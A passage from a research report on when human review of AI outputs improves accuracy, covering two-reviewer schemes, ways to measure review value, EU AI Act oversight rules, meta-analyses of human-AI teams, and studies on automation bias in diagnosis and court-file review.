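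| One reviewer | 60% | 5% | 94.3% |
| Either of two reviewers | 84% | 9.75% | 90.1% |
| Only both together | 36% | 0.25% | 98.5% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before an output is changed turns a harmful review into a slightly helpful one. It also adds little work, because the second reviewer needs to see only the outputs that the first wants to change, which here is about 61 in every 1,000. The organisation should mix in some outputs that the first reviewer accepted, so that the second can't guess the first's decision.

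If missed errors do much more harm than needless changes, it may be better to let either reviewer change an output alone. An organisation can also reserve second reviewers for the riskiest cases, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.

### Measuring whether review helps

To calculate any of this, an organisation must keep both the AI's original output and the corrected version, as companies do to measure forecast value added. It then needs someone to score both versions of a random sample of outputs without knowing which is which. That person should establish the right answer before seeing either version.

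The sample should include outputs that reviewers left alone, since these may contain errors they missed. Outputs that skipped review also need checking, in case the AI becomes less reliable without anyone noticing. Sending reviewers a few random outputs that the AI is confident about also helps. Without these, the organisation will stop learning how accurate people are on such outputs and have no basis for moving the cut-off when the AI or the staff change.

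When AI errors are rare, measuring how often a reviewer fixes them requires a large sample. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain only about 20 errors, too few for a precise estimate.

If review isn't helping, the reviewers may have no useful information, or they may have some and use it badly. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a test that can separate these explanations. The test uses groups of cases that are *indistinguishable* to a set of algorithms, meaning that within a group, none of the algorithms' predictions has more than a negligible relationship with the outcome. If an expert's judgments still tend to match the outcomes within that group, the expert has useful information that the algorithms' predictions don't capture.

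This information can provably improve predictions. Within a perfectly indistinguishable group, a simple formula based on the expert's judgment has a lower mean squared error than any of the algorithms. The improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between judgment and outcome (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together). For a covariance of 0.1, the error falls by at least 0.04. By comparison, always predicting 50% for a yes-or-no outcome gives an error of 0.25.

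They tried the test on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists was the reference standard. All eight algorithms predicted atelectasis for the same 148 patients (29.6%). The published rates imply these counts for that group:

| | Patients judged clear | Correctly judged clear | Right overall, out of 148 |
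|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 107 |

Only 28% of the group were actually clear, compared with 41% to 53% of the patients the radiologists judged clear, so the radiologists had information that the algorithms lacked. Yet replacing the algorithms' answers with the radiologists' would have gained at most one correct answer, and with the second radiologist it would have lost nine. A hospital could still use the radiologists' doubts to decide which patients need another scan.

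Alur and colleagues also found that people can add information even when they are less accurate than an algorithm. When people guessed from a photograph whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle, the best performers were right 67.3% of the time and an algorithm 72.2%. Among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, people's guesses still helped predict the outcome.

To test how much unused information people had, the researchers in the fact-checking experiment later trained a statistical model to combine each person's probability with the AI's. It was 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% from dividing the statements between people and the AI. People therefore had almost nothing to add on statements where the AI was confident, and asking for their opinions would have wasted their time. The result could differ with another AI or with professional fact-checkers, so an organisation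 should repeat the test when it changes its AI or its reviewers.

### What EU law requires

The law may limit an organisation's choice. In the EU, the AI Act sets rules on human oversight for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and deciding who gets public benefits, and some AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

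Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, how independently it operates and how people use it. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias, and override an output or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

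The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

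The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the 2026 amendments and shows no changes to the wording of Articles 14 or 26. But a new provision lets the European Commission limit Article 14 and some other requirements for AI in products where existing safety law gives at least equal protection. The amendments also softened a separate duty on AI training for staff. Organisations must still help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

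Article 14 leaves room for selective review because it doesn't require a person to check every output. Other rules may be stricter. For example, EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and NICE requires a health professional to review every AI-drawn radiotherapy outline. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers' corrections make outputs more accurate. The technical standards that support the Act may give more detailed guidance, but according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality.

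## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasts, X-rays and bail decisions have different measures of success, so their results can't simply be averaged. A meta-analysis addresses this by converting the results of many experiments to one scale. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released one with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all about people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

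Their scale is *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. People with AI did better than people alone by a *g* of 0.53. If people alone averaged 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would average about 65. If the scores also followed a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of the people without it.

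Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). On the same test, if the AI was the better of the two and averaged 70 alone, people using it would average 66.5.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had already found this pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. The older one is more relevant to bail scores and chest X-rays, because the 2026 analysis covers only generative AI.

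### How far to trust the averages

Results varied widely in the 2026 analysis, and about 93% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular use. An organisation whose staff edit translations could easily see a gain, even though the average effect was a loss.

The two averages also come from different sets of experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and researchers may have done so mainly where they expected the AI to do well. The baseline is also slightly too high, because picking whichever scored higher in a small experiment partly selects for luck. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can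 happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results.

AI agents did nearly all the work, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first decisions about which papers looked relevant and 83% of those about which to include, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were just as small. The second agent's results are reassuring, but they don't prove the work was correct, because two AI systems can make the same mistake, as two annotators can.

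### Who does better alone

In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), in which participants saw suggestions from a mock AI.

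| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be right, but part of the pattern comes from the baseline that people with AI had to beat. AI help raised people's accuracy more on hotel reviews (14 points) than on birds (9 points). The bird result counts as synergy because people with AI only had to beat the 81% that people scored alone, whereas on hotel reviews they had to beat an AI that was far more accurate than people alone.

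Annotators in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) also achieved synergy. They labelled videos more accurately with AI help than by hand, and their hand labels were more accurate than the AI's alone.

The 2026 analysis gives less support to the idea that strong reviewers gain most. People with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, the pair only has to beat the person to achieve synergy, so the encouraging 2024 result may not carry over to generative AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points to how much information the AI has that the person lacks, which neither meta-analysis measured.

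Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results in 2026, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a clear answer. This association fits the fact-checking experiment, where sending people only the uncertain statements beat both the AI alone and people with AI. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat all such associations as exploratory. They tested many features one at a time, and experiments that divide the work probably differ from the others in other ways too.

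### Explanations and feedback

Explanations from the AI made no clear difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed record. Its review of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis found that a typical participant did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice or learning which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback.

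When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than that baseline (g = 0.30), though the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may explain the difference, since someone who never learns the right answer can't tell whether a persuasive explanation was a good one. But none of the studies randomly varied feedback, and the 0.30 estimate comes from only 24 comparisons.

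Feedback has also worked poorly in other cases. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and remained overconfident. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Demand planners and bail judges get the answer weeks later or never.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the settings covered so far. Most entries rest on one or two studies.

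| Case | Private information? | Could reviewers see the error? | AI compared with the reviewer | Effort of a correction | Right answer? | Did correction beat the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Sometimes | Only after the sales came in | Rarely measured | Low | Yes, later sales | Often when lowering a forecast, less often when raising it |
| Chest X-rays | Yes | Often unclear | Better than 78% of radiologists | Low | Panel's opinion | No, except where the AI was unsure |
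| Radiotherapy outlines | Sometimes | Yes for sharp edges, less so for blurred ones | Usually worse than drawing by hand | High | Experts' outlines | Yes, in small studies |
| Data labels | Rarely | Depends on knowing the rules | About equal in one blind comparison | Low | For facts, not for opinions | Hardly tested on an AI's own errors |
| Translations | Sometimes | Easy to miss in fluent text | Depends on the language | Medium | Several good versions | Yes with ordinary software, untested with the best |
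| Replies to patients | Yes | Omissions were hard to see | Unclear | Medium | Partly | Never tested |
| Bail | Yes | Not for people the judge detained | Better than about 90% of judges | Low | Only for people released | Not for most judges |
| Child welfare | Yes | Partly | About equal | Low to medium | Partly | Unclear |
| Breast screening | Not studied | Sometimes | Close to two radiologists | Low | Later diagnoses | Depends on the cost of false alarms |
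| AI agents' requests | Yes, the user's aims | Hard at the agent's pace | Not measured | Low to approve, high to check | Varies | Never tested |
| Fact-checking | Through a web search | Yes, by looking it up | Slightly better | Medium | Usually | Only where the AI was unsure |

Reviewers had private information in most of these cases, including several where their corrections made things worse. Demand planners seem to have used that information well mainly when they made large cuts to forecasts, and many bail judges relied on facts that predicted little.

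The clearest gains over the AI alone came in radiotherapy outlines and translations, where a careful person could usually do better than the AI tested. We would expect this from the break-even conditions, which also suggest that the gains will shrink as the AI improves.

The effort column is harder to interpret. Reviewers made many needless changes when a correction took only a click or a new number, but those cases also differ from the others in many ways. Only the emissions experiment varied effort directly, and its results suggest that extra effort helps when the AI is good and hurts when it is bad.

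Several cases, including chest X-rays and bail, contain both gains and losses that don't show up in an average. An organisation that measures only overall accuracy could therefore abandon corrections that help, or keep ones that hurt.

For drafted replies and AI agents, two of the newest uses, nobody has compared the reviewed output with what the AI would have produced alone.

### When the AI gets steadily worse

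The table doesn't show whether people catch errors once the evidence is in front of them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

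The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had set its answers themselves. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was right nine times out of ten on the first set, so to score only 81%, participants must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its right answers. On the last ten, all of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants accepted 42% of them.

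The recordings hadn't become harder. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first answers didn't change significantly over the session. On the last 30 recordings, people were less accurate after seeing the advice than without it. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

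A real fault might be more obvious or more subtle than this one. Everyone saw the worst advice last, so fatigue may have contributed, and the mismatched pictures may have confused people as well as warning them. But the general result isn't unusual. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians trained in AI received either sound advice or advice that included errors. Those who saw errors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. This comparison doesn't show how the physicians would have scored without advice.

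### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer is a popular remedy for anchoring and habitual approval. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but overall it made no difference. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer straight away were right 65% of the time. That gap could be chance, since each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, but it gives no sign that judging first helped.

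People can still change their answers after recording them. As the AI got worse, participants became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. If so, telling reviewers about an AI's past accuracy can backfire once the AI has become less accurate.

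The endoscopists and the radiologists reading knee scans also judged first, and only the endoscopists improved on their AI.

First answers could still be useful to the organisation. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. On yes-or-no questions, the doctor's first answers will differ from those of a 90% accurate AI about 26% of the time. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, they will differ half the time, and if the AI is always wrong, they will differ 80% of the time. A manager who tracks the rate of disagreement across many doctors could notice the fault even if each doctor blames themselves. The manager wouldn't know at first whether the AI or the doctors had changed, but would know to check a sample. First answers also show how accurate people are without the AI, which most organisations never measure.

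### Advice that reviewers can look up

Reviewers did much better in a July 2026 study of court files. When someone sues over a debt and the other side never responds, the court can issue a *default judgment* for the party that sued. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each such case, and the files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

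In one study, researchers built an assistant that checks each case file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, a language model picks out relevant quotes and tables, and the software discards any it can't find in the original documents. The model then uses the rest to write a recommendation, with links to the highlighted passages. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case.

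| Accuracy | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were also 26% faster. This is clear augmentation, but the one-point edge over the assistant alone isn't statistically significant.

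Much of the gain came from fewer wrong rejections. When students rejected a case over the date of last payment, those working alone were right 41% of the time and those with the assistant were right 57% of the time. The results for finding real defects were mixed. Of the 18 cases where the amounts didn't match, students with the assistant caught 17 and students working alone caught 11. Of the 19 cases with an address problem, students with the assistant caught one fewer than students working alone.

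The AI was right about nine times in ten both on the court files and in the first part of the heart-sound experiment. Yet people were nine points less accurate than the AI when they classified heart sounds, and no less accurate on average when they reviewed court files. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A student can click on a quote and see at once whether it contains the date of the last payment, which is quicker than finding the date in 55 pages, whereas a doctor who wants to check the AI's classification of a heart sound has to make the diagnosis again.

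We can't attribute the result to the citations alone, because no group saw the assistant's recommendations without them. The two studies also involved different people and different kinds of error, and the first heart-sound figure comes from only ten recordings. The court assistant never malfunctioned, so we don't know whether the students would have noticed if it had. Citations also help less with omissions, as in the AI-drafted reply that didn't ask whether a patient was pregnant.

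The students had more time than court staff and much less experience. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which should show whether reviewers keep opening the links once they trust the assistant.

### Why some results conflict

Some findings conflict because the reviewers differed. Bail judges who used the same algorithm got very different results, and in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones.

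Differences between the reviewers may also explain part of the disagreement about why people underuse AI. The fact-checkers mainly trusted their own evidence too much, while the radiologists reading chest X-rays seemed to give the AI too little weight. Yet Agarwal and colleagues report that only 16% of the radiologists considered the AI inaccurate in a survey after the experiment. The difference could be real, since the fact-checkers were members of the public and the radiologists were professionals. But the evidence that the radiologists neglected the AI was weak, so part of the disagreement is probably due to measurement.

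In other cases, the results differ because the AI models differ in quality. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with a much better model, the fact-checkers had far less to add, so two studies of what reviewers add can disagree just because one is two years older.

The radiotherapy results are harder to explain. In the Norwegian study, edited AI outlines of organs in the head and neck were slightly better than hand-drawn ones. In the other study, two oncologists did worse when they edited AI outlines of the prostate than when they drew their own. Three factors could each explain some of the difference: the prostate has blurred edges, the AI's drafts of it were poorer, and the Norwegian reference outlines came from the editors' own department. We can't tell from these two studies how much each factor contributed.

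In other cases, changing only how performance is evaluated changes the conclusion. Whether raising the manufacturers' forecasts helped depends on whether error is measured by the average or the median, and whether the Allegheny screening tool outperformed the screeners depends on the version of the data. The chest X-ray AI outperformed most radiologists by one standard and fewer than half by another.

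A high score can also reflect agreement with human labels more than quality. The language models that labelled teachers' messages looked poor until an expert compared their labels with the human ones without knowing which were which. Anyone who scored the models against the human labels would have counted even needless corrections as improvements.
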